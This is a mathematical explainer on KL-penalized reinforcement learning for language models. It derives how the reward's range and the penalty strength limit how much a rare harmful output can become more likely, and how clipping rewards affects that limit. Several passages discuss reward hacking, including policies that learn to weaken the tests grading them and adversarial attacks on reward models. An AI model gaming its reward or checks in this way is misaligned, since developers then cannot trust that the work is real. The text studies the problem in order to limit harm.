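# Bounded and transformed rewards, and whether they limit harm after KL-regularized training

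## Why does the limit on harm depend on the range of the reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model is then trained further to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, a grader that checks the final answer or runs the code often replaces the reward model. In both cases the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a quality that developers cannot measure directly. For some answers the score departs from that quality, and training tends to lead the model to those answers. This is usually called reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, defines a proxy as hackable if some policy that maximizes it does worse on the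 true reward than the model did before training.

The standard precaution is to penalize the model for moving away from what it was before this training. The earlier model is called the reference policy, written π_ref, and a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy π is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference rarely produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty as a trust region around the reference, which has the fluency and instruction-following that the model has already learned.

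Suppose the reference policy gives some dangerous answer once in a million tries. After training with the KL penalty, that rate might stay at a few in a million or rise to one in two, depending on the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Knowing the KL divergence alone is not enough to tell which will happen.

### The objective and its exact optimum

Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. Training with a KL penalty aims to maximize

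J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which Ziegler and colleagues carried over to language models in 2019. With β = 0 the reference policy drops out of the objective altogether, and nothing holds the new policy near it.

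For β > 0 the best policy has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

The normalizer Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses from the reference policy, and it makes the new probabilities sum to one. This operation, which statisticians call exponential tilting, multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The derivation takes a few lines. For any policy π, the definition of π* gives

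log(π(y)/π*(y)) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β + log Z.

Average both sides over responses drawn from π and multiply by β. The left side becomes β·KL(π‖π*), and the first two terms on the right become −J(π). Rearranged, this says

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores exactly β·KL(π‖π*) lower. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the formula in much the same way, using only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative, and notes that several fields found it independently. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) starts from the same identity to build a training method for language-model agents.

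### From the range to a cap

Let R be the reward range: the highest possible reward on the prompt, r_max, minus the lowest, r_min. The density ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Its numerator is at most exp(r_max/β). Its denominator is an average of exponentials of the same kind, so it is at least exp(r_min/β). Dividing one by the other gives

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R/β).

No response can become more likely than this factor times its original probability. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, which cancels. Doubling both the rewards and β also leaves the optimum unchanged, so the limit depends only on the reward's range divided by β.

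What holds for each response holds for any set of them. If the reference policy produces a harmful behaviour with base rate p, the optimum produces it with probability at most p·exp(R/β). The same factor covers harms that come in degrees. Give every response a harm score of zero or more, and the expected harm under π* is at most exp(R/β) times the expected harm under π_ref. With R/β = 5 the factor is 148, and a one-in-a-million harm stays below 1.5 in ten thousand. (This is the crudest form of the cap, since Z usually lies well above its minimum.)

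The product p·exp(R/β) can exceed one, which no probability does, so it helps to have the exact worst case. He and colleagues state the step that leads to it: under the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses equals their old ratio times exp((difference in reward)/β). That extra factor is at most exp(R/β) for any harmful response set against any harmless one, so the odds of harm grow by at most exp(R/β), from p/(1−p). Turning odds back into a probability gives

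p·exp(R/β) / (p·exp(R/β) + 1 − p).

A reward function that gives every harmful response the maximum reward and every harmless response the minimum attains this value. The product p·exp(R/β) is close to the exact value while the product is small. When p equals exp(−R/β), the product is one and so places no limit on the probability of harm, while the true worst case is about one half.

Real reward models are rarely that perverse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the tilt changes the average of any quantity by exactly its covariance with exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by Z. A harm therefore becomes more frequent only if it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the reference policy's responses. Harms that the reward model reliably penalizes become rarer. The cap matters for harms that the reward model fails to penalize or wrongly rewards, and it is useful because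 nobody has to know in advance which harms those are.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound closely related to the cap in *SAGE*, but their worry is that training may change the policy too little. They study long reasoning problems in which a reward between 0 and R_max arrives only at the end, and only for successful attempts. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the total variation distance between the optimal policy and the reference is at most (exp(R_max/λ) − 1)·p, where λ is their penalty coefficient. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event, so the probability of any behaviour on such a problem can change by at most this amount. If only harmful responses earn reward, p is the base rate of harm, and adding the maximum change to p gives the cap, p·exp(R_max/λ). Zeng and colleagues conclude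 that training has little effect when success is rare. By the same arithmetic, a reward range that keeps a one-in-a-million harm rare also prevents training from making an equally rare correct proof common.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Checking only that the KL divergence is small after training, without relying on the range of the reward, gives much weaker protection against harm.

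Keeping the KL divergence from the reference policy finite does rule out any outcome that is impossible under that policy, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation as a penalty. But language models give positive probability to practically every string of text, so the harms at issue are rare rather than impossible, and the guarantee for rare events is weak. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a bound which implies that if a policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most K, an event with reference probability p has probability at most (K + log 2)/log(1/p) under the new policy. They extend the bound to quantities between zero and one, so it also covers graded harms.

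For p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 1 nat, the formula gives 0.12, which is slightly loose. The exact maximum is the value of a that solves a·log(a/p) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−p)) = K, which is about 0.095. A policy one nat from the reference can therefore raise the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to nearly one in ten. It does this by multiplying the probability of every harmful response by about 95,000 and reducing the probability of every other response by about a tenth. The KL divergence stays low because it averages the logarithms of these ratios under the policy. The logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5, and its weight in the average is 9.5%.

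A tilt with R/β = 2.83 also has a KL divergence of at most one nat. The proof comes from differential privacy, a field that limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person and that also studies pairs of distributions whose log density ratio varies within a fixed width. For width ε, the result in *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (2023) implies a KL divergence of at most ε²/8, which reaches one nat at ε = √8, or about 2.83. *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2025) gives the tight bound, which is 0.91 nats at this width. The tilt's density ratio is at most exp(2.83), about 17, so the harm stays below 1.7×10⁻⁵, more than five thousand times lower than 0.095 at the same limit on KL divergence.

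The gap widens as the harm gets rarer. When the harm's initial probability p falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the worst case under a KL limit of one nat only about halves, to 0.043, while the worst case under the tilt falls by the full factor of a million.

The policy that reaches 0.095 is also a tilt, so tilting does not by itself make a policy safe. This policy is the exact optimum for a two-level reward that scores harmful answers higher, with R/β of about 11.6. Its KL divergence is small because so few of the reference policy's responses earn the high reward. A KL divergence of one nat is therefore compatible with a density-ratio cap of 17 and with one near 100,000, depending on the range of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Rényi divergences, a family that includes both the KL divergence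 (order one) and the logarithm of the largest density ratio (order infinity). Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so R/β limits every order by limiting the divergence of order infinity. A limit on the KL divergence alone does not limit the largest density ratio.

### What happens without a bound

Suppose that rewards under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution, and that β = 0.2. The tilt multiplies this density by exp(5r), which moves the mean from 0 to 5 and leaves the spread unchanged. The probability of a response with a reward above 5 rises from 2.9×10⁻⁷ under the reference policy to 0.5 under the optimum.

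That is a factor of 1.7 million, and the factor is larger at higher rewards. The probability of a response with a reward above 8 rises from 6×10⁻¹⁶ to 0.0013, a factor of about two trillion. The density ratio at reward r is exp(5r − 12.5), which grows without limit as r increases. A heavier penalty makes the ratio grow more slowly, but it still has no upper limit. At β = 1, a harm that fills the top millionth of the reward distribution becomes about 90 times more likely, and one that fills the top trillionth about 800 times. A bounded reward sets the same maximum factor for every harm, however rare, but with this unbounded reward the rarest harms can increase by the largest factors, so a low base rate protects less than it appears to.

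The reward in any deployed system is technically bounded, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length has finitely many responses, and one of them has the highest score. But this bound is too loose to be useful. If the scores in the example extended eight standard deviations on either side of the mean, R/β would be 80 and the cap would be about 5×10³⁴.

### Heavy and light tails

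The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding a value x. The normal distribution's tail falls off faster than any exponential, so Z is finite and an optimum exists. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls off more slowly than every exponential, meaning that for every t > 0, exp(t·x) times the tail probability goes to infinity as x grows. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are examples. Distributions that are not heavy-tailed are usually called light-tailed.

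With heavy-tailed rewards, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β. The tilt then does not exist, and the objective has no maximum because policies can make it arbitrarily large. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above x falls as exp(−x), the optimum exists for β above 1 but not below it. Dymetman's version of the formula requires Z, the average of exp(r/β), to be finite, and notes that a reward with an upper bound always meets this condition.

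The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, any target M and any positive KL budget ε, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. To construct one, the proof raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c. The mean rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now score more than t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of a reward above t. Under heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

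Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls as 1/x³. With the threshold at 10,000 and c at 10, the probability of a reward beyond the threshold rises from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, the mean reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. A developer watching the KL divergence would see little change in the policy, even though some responses had become a billion times more likely.

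A second result extends this to language models, using the fact that text generation only appends tokens and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The consequence for quality applies when the proxy reward is true quality plus an error, with quality light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed enough to make the proxy heavy-tailed. As the allowed KL divergence goes to zero, the proxy reward can then still go to infinity while true quality ends up no higher than at the start. With light tails, a KL limit does hold down the average reward. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality under the optimum grows without bound as β falls. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. They cite Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that heavy optimization against small reward models lowers true quality, which the light-tailed theorem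 would rule out if errors were independent.

Even if the light-tail results hold in full, they concern averages. Light tails prevent the runaway case but don't usefully cap the probability of a particular harm. The normal example above has light tails, and the probability of harm still rose from three in ten million to one in two.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two actual reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model built on Pythia 1.4B, are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and with Starling they also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the plots of Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial token sequences. The best one scored 2.24 on Starling against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about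 −1,340, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They consider this consistent with light tails, though they searched only a small fraction of the possible sequences. A sample of 16,000 also provides very little evidence about one-in-a-million events, and the question about harm concerns events that rare.

In more recent work, Zhang and colleagues also find that widely used open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a small Qwen model, under a KL penalty, to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, directly in token space, the upper tail of the rewards became visibly heavier than normal. The attacked score kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rewards that look light-tailed on samples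 from the reference policy can therefore have a heavier tail on the responses that training finds.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which stretched the extremes without changing the ranking of the answers. When they trained on these stretched rewards with the KL penalty at β = 1, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. I would not read this as a clean test of tail shape, because a high power also enlarges every score above one and so weakens the penalty relative to the reward. On the account given here, stretching the extremes and weakening the penalty are the same change, since both increase R/β.

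Kwa and colleagues remark that a light-tailed or bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The bound has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. If training instead maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid of E[r], they argue that under heavy-tailed error every near-optimal policy has true quality close to the baseline. Heavy tails allow a high average reward even when the KL divergence is tiny, and the bounded function leaves little to gain from more reward, so the policy does best by shrinking the KL divergence toward zero.

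### The conditions on the cap

The inequality π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R/β) holds for the exact optimum, but a policy that only approximates the optimum may violate it.

The limit also applies to each prompt separately, and base rates vary widely between prompts. If the same R and β apply throughout, the average rate of harm over a set of prompts is at most exp(R/β) times the average base rate. But even a set with a low average can include prompts on which the reference policy was already unreliable. On a prompt where the reference policy does harm 20% of the time, a tilt with R/β = 2.83 can raise the rate to 81%. A cap on the multiplier is useful only where the base rate p is well below exp(−R/β), so it cannot replace work on the reference policy.

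The reference must also stay fixed. Some methods change it during training. He et al. periodically replace it with a recent snapshot of the policy, and the method in Zhang's paper on agents measures the penalty from the checkpoint that generated the data. Each completed step then has its own cap, and the caps multiply. Four successive optima at R/β = 2.83 allow a total factor of about 82,000, which could raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to 7.6%.

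In tasks with several steps, R is the range of the summed reward. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, which the reference policy picks with equal probability, and an episode of random length. The optimum picks the rewarded action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)) at each step, so the density ratio of an unbroken run of that action grows exponentially with its length. At β = 1, twenty steps already give a factor of about 2,000, although no single reward exceeds 1. When the environment is random, the optimum is also no longer a simple tilt of whole episodes, because the policy controls only its own actions. The paper constructs a chain of states in which every final value lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, yet the policy's preference for continuing compounds from one state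 to the next. Neither problem arises for a single written answer scored once at the end, but both can arise for an agent that calls tools with unpredictable outputs, where a bound on the final score does not by itself bound exp(R/β).

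## How large is the factor at the penalty strengths used in training?

A grader that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one has a reward range R of 1, so the cap exp(R/β) is a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a harm with a base rate of one in a million stays below about 2.2%. At β = 0.02 the factor is about 5×10²¹, so it limits only harms with a base rate below about 2×10⁻²², which is far too rare to measure.

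### Penalty coefficients in published training runs

Many recent runs use no KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists the settings of five runs on an NVIDIA model, none of which has a KL term. *CUA-Gym* (2026), on agents that operate computers, sets β to zero because early trials at 0.001 and 0.01 improved neither stability nor task success, and because dropping the reference model frees memory. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) sets β to zero even in the stage that trains on a reward model, whose scores it describes as unbounded.

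Developers who keep a KL penalty usually set its coefficient low. Most of these runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.002. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses 0.0001 for Qwen base models and 0.01 for a Llama model already tuned to follow instructions, while *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses 0.001 for chat and no penalty for mathematics and code. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also uses 0.001, but it replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the cap then applies relative to the new reference.

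Some papers report larger values of β. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) uses 0.04, and *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) adjusts β between 0.02 and 0.15 during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.03. The security model in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) was trained at 0.02. Its developers still had to add a penalty for badly formatted answers, because rewarding only the final answer encouraged degenerate reasoning, such as the single word "No". *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, gives β as 5 but divides it by the length of the response, so the effective value is about 0.03 on average and lower for long responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) put the useful values at 0.1 or below in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, which describes the method behind the Apertus setting.

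The reward range is known for two further runs. *Through the Valley* (2025) trains small models on a reward of exactly 0 or 1 with a coefficient of 0.0001. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) passes the reward through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and uses a coefficient of 0.005.

| β | exp(1/β) | A run or recommendation at this value |
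|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2×10⁴ | Top of the useful range in Matrenok and colleagues |
| 0.04 | 7×10¹⁰ | *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* |
| 0.03 | 3×10¹⁴ | *Apertus*, on average |
| 0.02 | 5×10²¹ | *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* |
| 0.01 | 3×10⁴³ | *EfficientRollout*, Llama model |
| 0.005 | 7×10⁸⁶ | Fu and colleagues |
| 0.002 | 1×10²¹⁷ | *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* |
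| 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2×10⁴³⁴ | *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage |
| 0.0001 | 9×10⁴³⁴² | *Through the Valley* |

The middle column assumes R = 1. Some of these runs have other reward ranges, or rescale the rewards during training, but no plausible correction would make the factors in the lower rows small enough to be a useful limit. For example, a particular 500-token response has a probability of about 3×10⁻¹⁵¹ under the reference policy if each token has probability one half given the text before it. At β = 0.002, the cap would allow the optimal policy to give that exact response every time.

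Developers choose small coefficients because a strong penalty slows learning. *PAIR* (2026), another paper on agents, describes 0.01 as a "light anchor" that makes training steadier than it is with no penalty, while 0.1 or more visibly slows learning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes the same trade-off between reward and closeness to human writing, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. The evidence for weak penalties is more mixed when the reward model is imperfect. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell, but a separate judge preferred the policy's answers more often.

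A reported coefficient is also not always the β in the formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that older methods subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the usual GRPO term estimates the KL divergence correctly but gives a biased gradient for the KL-regularized objective. Another common choice, putting the plain log-ratio in the loss, is equivalent on average to having no penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a correction that removes the bias in GRPO's term. Without such a correction, the optimum described in the table is not exactly the one that the training run was optimizing toward.

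### A sharper cap from the average reward

The largest density ratio, exp(r_max/β)/Z, is often far below the range bound, because that bound uses the lowest possible value of Z. It is hard to estimate Z directly because rare high rewards dominate the average that defines it. For rewards with a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. A lower bound on Z is much easier to get, and it is enough to bound the ratio from above.

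The first such bound uses the mean reward under the reference policy, written μ. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(r/β) is at least the exponential of the average of r/β:

Z ≥ exp(μ/β).

Dividing exp(r_max/β) by this gives

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp((r_max − μ)/β).

The cap no longer depends on the minimum reward, so a reward with an upper limit but no lower one still gives a finite cap, provided its mean is finite.

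The new cap helps more when the reference policy already has a high mean reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a mean of 0.5, the new cap is the square root of the old one, or 7×10¹⁰ at β = 0.02. With a mean of 0.9, it is 148 at the same β. But at β = 0.005, the cap is 5×10⁸ even with a mean of 0.9, because the gap between the mean and the maximum reward is twenty times β.

### Sharing the ceiling

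The second bound can be small at any β. Let q, the ceiling mass, be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that receive the maximum reward. The tilt multiplies the probability of each of these responses by the same factor m, because they have the same reward. Their total probability after the tilt, q·m, cannot exceed one, so m is at most 1/q. Responses with lower rewards have smaller factors, so 1/q is an upper bound on the factor for every response.

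A harmful response at the reward ceiling becomes more likely by the same factor as every other response there. If the reference policy solves a problem 30% of the time and the grader gives only 0 or 1, no response can become more than 3.3 times as likely. If the reference policy produces a cheat that passes the grader once in a million tries, training can raise that rate to at most 3.3 in a million. This limit holds even at the β of 0.0001 in *Through the Valley*, where the range bound has more than four thousand digits.

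Real scores are seldom exactly tied, so a version with some slack is more useful. For any δ ≥ 0, let q_δ be the reference probability of scoring at least r_max − δ. Every term in the average that defines Z is positive, so dropping the responses below that level can only lower it:

Z ≥ q_δ·exp((r_max − δ)/β).

Dividing as before gives

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(δ/β)/q_δ.

Setting δ to zero recovers 1/q. Every δ gives a valid cap, so one can use the smallest cap. If 20% of responses score within 0.05 of the maximum, the cap is about 8 at β = 0.1 and 61 at β = 0.02, but 110,000 at β = 0.005. The cap is useful only if the probability mass counted in q lies within a few multiples of β of the maximum.

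Both caps are cases of the inequality log Z ≥ J(π)/β, which holds for every policy π. It follows from the identity J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*) in the derivation of the optimum, and Dymetman presents it as the Gibbs variational principle. Choosing π = π_ref gives the Jensen cap. Choosing π_ref restricted to responses near the ceiling gives the second cap, because the KL divergence of that restriction from π_ref is log(1/q_δ). Other choices of π can give a tighter cap than either. For example, if 1% of responses score −100 and drag down the mean, restricting π_ref to the other 99% removes them from the average and adds only 0.01 nats of KL divergence.

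If the maximum reward is known, a developer can estimate q_δ from a few hundred ordinary responses per prompt, without knowing what the harms are. For a raw reward model, the maximum is usually unknown. The best score in a sample can't replace it, because the responses that matter may score higher.

Ceiling mass gives no protection when only harmful responses earn the maximum reward. *Right in the Right Way* uses puzzles in which the model writes both a solution and the test that checks it, so it can earn full reward by weakening the test. Honest solutions also earn full reward, and they add to the ceiling mass q if the reference policy finds them often. If it almost never finds them, q may be little more than the base rate of cheating, and the optimum may cheat nearly every time.

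Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case in which the reference policy gives a bad output with probability ε and the proxy scores bad outputs higher than good ones by a margin γ. This two-level reward attains the worst case under the range bound, with γ as the range. The optimal policy gives a bad output half the time when γ = β·log((1−ε)/ε). For a one-in-a-million output, that margin is 1.4 at β = 0.1, which is larger than a reward between 0 and 1 allows. It falls to 0.07 at β = 0.005 and 0.014 at β = 0.001. Errors as small as these last two, on such rare outputs, would be hard to detect by testing the proxy on the reference policy's responses.

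The density-ratio cap also determines how far such a test can be trusted. Dandapanthula and colleagues compare a policy trained on a proxy with one trained on the true reward, scoring both on the KL-regularized objective with the true reward. They prove that the proxy-trained policy scores lower by at most C/(2β) times the variance of the proxy's error on a labelled sample. If the sample comes from the reference policy, C is the largest density ratio among the optimal policies for all rewards on the straight line between the proxy and the true reward. A small error variance is therefore reassuring only if C is also small.

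The cap of 1/q holds only if there is some KL penalty, however weak. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to top-scoring responses, which has a density ratio of exactly 1/q on those responses. At β = 0, every policy that gives only top-scoring responses is optimal, including one that always repeats the same harmful answer, if that answer gets the top score. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee this cap in the runs with no KL term, even when the grader is binary and the reference policy solves most problems.

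### What remains when the reward has no upper limit

With an unbounded reward no finite factor covers every response, but light tails still give a weaker limit. Let E be a set of harmful responses with base rate p. Its probability under the optimum is the reference average of exp(r/β) counted only over E, divided by Z. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by separate averages of powers of its factors. Applied here, it gives for any α > 1

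π*(E) ≤ Z⁻¹·(E_ref[exp(αr/β)])^(1/α)·p^(1−1/α),

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. The bound requires the average of exp(αr/β) to be finite.

The limit shrinks as a power of p, more slowly than p. With α = 2 it falls with the square root, so a harm that is a hundred times rarer has a limit only ten times lower. A larger α brings the power closer to one, but it makes the constant in front bigger, and the average may become infinite. If the probability of a reward above x falls as exp(−x), the average is finite only for α below β, so at β = 2 the power stays below one half. The exact optimum is no better, since it raises the probability of a harm occupying the top millionth of the rewards to one in a thousand.

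Normal rewards allow every α. With standard deviation σ, the best choice is α = β·√(2·log(1/p))/σ, and the bound becomes

π*(E) ≤ exp(−(√log(1/p) − σ/(β√2))²),

as long as log(1/p) is greater than σ²/(2β²). For rarer harms the bound is informative, and for more common ones it is not. The table compares it with the exact probability of a harm that occupies the very top of the reward distribution, which is the worst case.

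| β, in standard deviations of the reward | p = 10⁻⁶: bound | p = 10⁻⁶: exact | p = 10⁻¹²: bound | p = 10⁻¹²: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | 8.7×10⁻⁵ | 1.0×10⁻⁹ | 8.0×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0029 | 3.9×10⁻⁷ | 2.4×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | no limit | above 0.999 | no limit | 0.998 |

The bound is close to the actual factor, so a tighter inequality would not help much. At β = 0.1, the top of the useful range in Matrenok and colleagues, the bound restricts only harms with base rates below 2×10⁻²². At β = 0.02, the threshold is about 10⁻⁵⁴³. Both figures assume that the rewards stay normally distributed much further into the tail than any sample could confirm.

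## What does clipping the reward guarantee?

Clipping a reward from above replaces every score over a chosen threshold with the threshold. A response scored at 800 then counts the same as one that just reaches the threshold. Developers know the maximum reward in advance and no longer need to know the shape of the reward distribution's tail above the threshold.

An upper clip at c trains the policy on min(r, c), a lower clip at b trains it on max(r, b), and a two-sided clip does both. Only the upper clip caps harm. If a response from the reference policy scores c or more with probability q, then by the ceiling-mass argument no response can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. The argument doesn't involve low scores, so the cap holds even if the reward has no minimum and the range R is infinite. An upper clip also keeps Z finite when the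 raw rewards are heavy-tailed.

A lower clip leaves high rewards unchanged but limits how far training can suppress a response. Suppose rewards follow a standard normal distribution, β = 1, and the reward model correctly gives some harmful response a score of −8. Without a clip, the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability by 0.0002. With a lower clip at −2, the multiplier is 0.08, so the harmful response is 400 times as likely as without the clip. It still becomes rarer than under the reference policy, because a response with the minimum reward can never gain probability.

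### A clipped normal reward

If the standard normal reward from the earlier example is clipped from above at 2, the reference policy reaches the threshold with probability q = 0.0228, so the density ratio is at most 1/q, or about 44. If the harmful outputs are exactly those with an unclipped reward above 5, their probability is 2.9×10⁻⁷ under the reference policy and stays below 1.3×10⁻⁵ under the optimal policy for any β above zero.

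The exact values follow from the normalizer, which has one term for responses below the threshold and one for the ceiling:

Z = exp(1/(2β²))·Φ(2 − 1/β) + q·exp(2/β),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The largest density ratio is exp(2/β)/Z.

| β | Largest density ratio, clipped | Probability of the harm, clipped | Probability of the harm, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|
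| 1 | 4.8 | 1.4×10⁻⁶ | 3.2×10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3.2×10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 7.3×10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 9.8×10⁻⁶ | above 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 42 | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | above 0.999 |
| approaching 0 | 44 | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | approaching 1 |

Clipping also limits the KL divergence, which can't exceed the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Here the divergence stays below 3.8 nats at every β. Without the clip it is 1/(2β²), which is 50 nats at β = 0.1.

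Clipping gives weak protection against common harms. If 1% of the base model's outputs are harmful and all of them score above the clipping threshold, they make up 44% of its outputs at the reward ceiling. The optimal policy's harm rate approaches 44% as β falls.

A developer has to estimate q from sampled responses and use a lower confidence limit on it to compute the cap. If 11 of 500 responses reach the threshold, a 95% lower confidence limit on q is about 0.012, which gives a cap of about 80. If none reach it, the lower limit is zero and this argument gives no cap.

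### One threshold for every prompt

The simplest practice is to apply one threshold to every prompt. Adding a lower clip makes R finite everywhere, but the ceiling mass varies from prompt to prompt.

If the threshold stays at 2 but rewards on a harder prompt have a mean of −3 and the same spread, the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, q is 2.9×10⁻⁷, and the cap is 3.5 million. At β = 0.1, exactly half of the responses from the optimum are at the ceiling. If only responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model score that high on this prompt, then half of the optimum's responses exploit the flaw despite the clip. On an easy prompt with a mean of 3, 84% of responses tie at the ceiling before training. The cap there is 1.2, and training can raise the clipped reward only slightly.

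Differences in scores between prompts need not reflect difficulty. The usual loss for training a reward model, as given in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 3 to every score on one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same thing on two prompts. A sample log in *PPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open training library TRL, lists summaries of two Reddit posts with scores of 3.9 and 6.8. Clipping at 5 would leave the first score unchanged and lower the second, but we can't tell from the log whether the second summary is better or its prompt draws higher scores.

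Fu and colleagues used a threshold of this kind in one comparison, training on min(r, 5.0) with no lower clip. The range bound doesn't apply because that reward has no minimum. The ceiling-mass cap still applies, and its size on each prompt depends on how often the reference policy's responses score 5 or more.

### A threshold for each prompt

A developer can get the same cap on every prompt by setting a separate threshold for each one. The developer samples responses to the prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and sets the threshold at the score that the top fraction q of responses reach. The cap is then 1/q for every β above zero.

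Sampling adds some error to the cap. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n sampled scores, with no ties, the true ceiling mass follows a beta distribution, and its reciprocal, the cap, averages n/(k−1). Using the sixth highest of 100 scores gives an average cap of 20. Using the highest gives an infinite average, because the best of 100 responses is occasionally so unusual that almost nothing else reaches its score. The samples must come from the reference policy, not the policy in training, or the threshold will rise along with the scores.

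As β approaches zero, this kind of clipping turns into a method that predates it. A response that falls short of the threshold by a gap g has its probability multiplied by exp(−g/β), relative to a response at the ceiling. That factor goes to zero for any positive gap. All the probability ends up on the ceiling, where the responses keep their old proportions because their rewards are equal. The limit is

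π_q(y) = π_ref(y)/q if y is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

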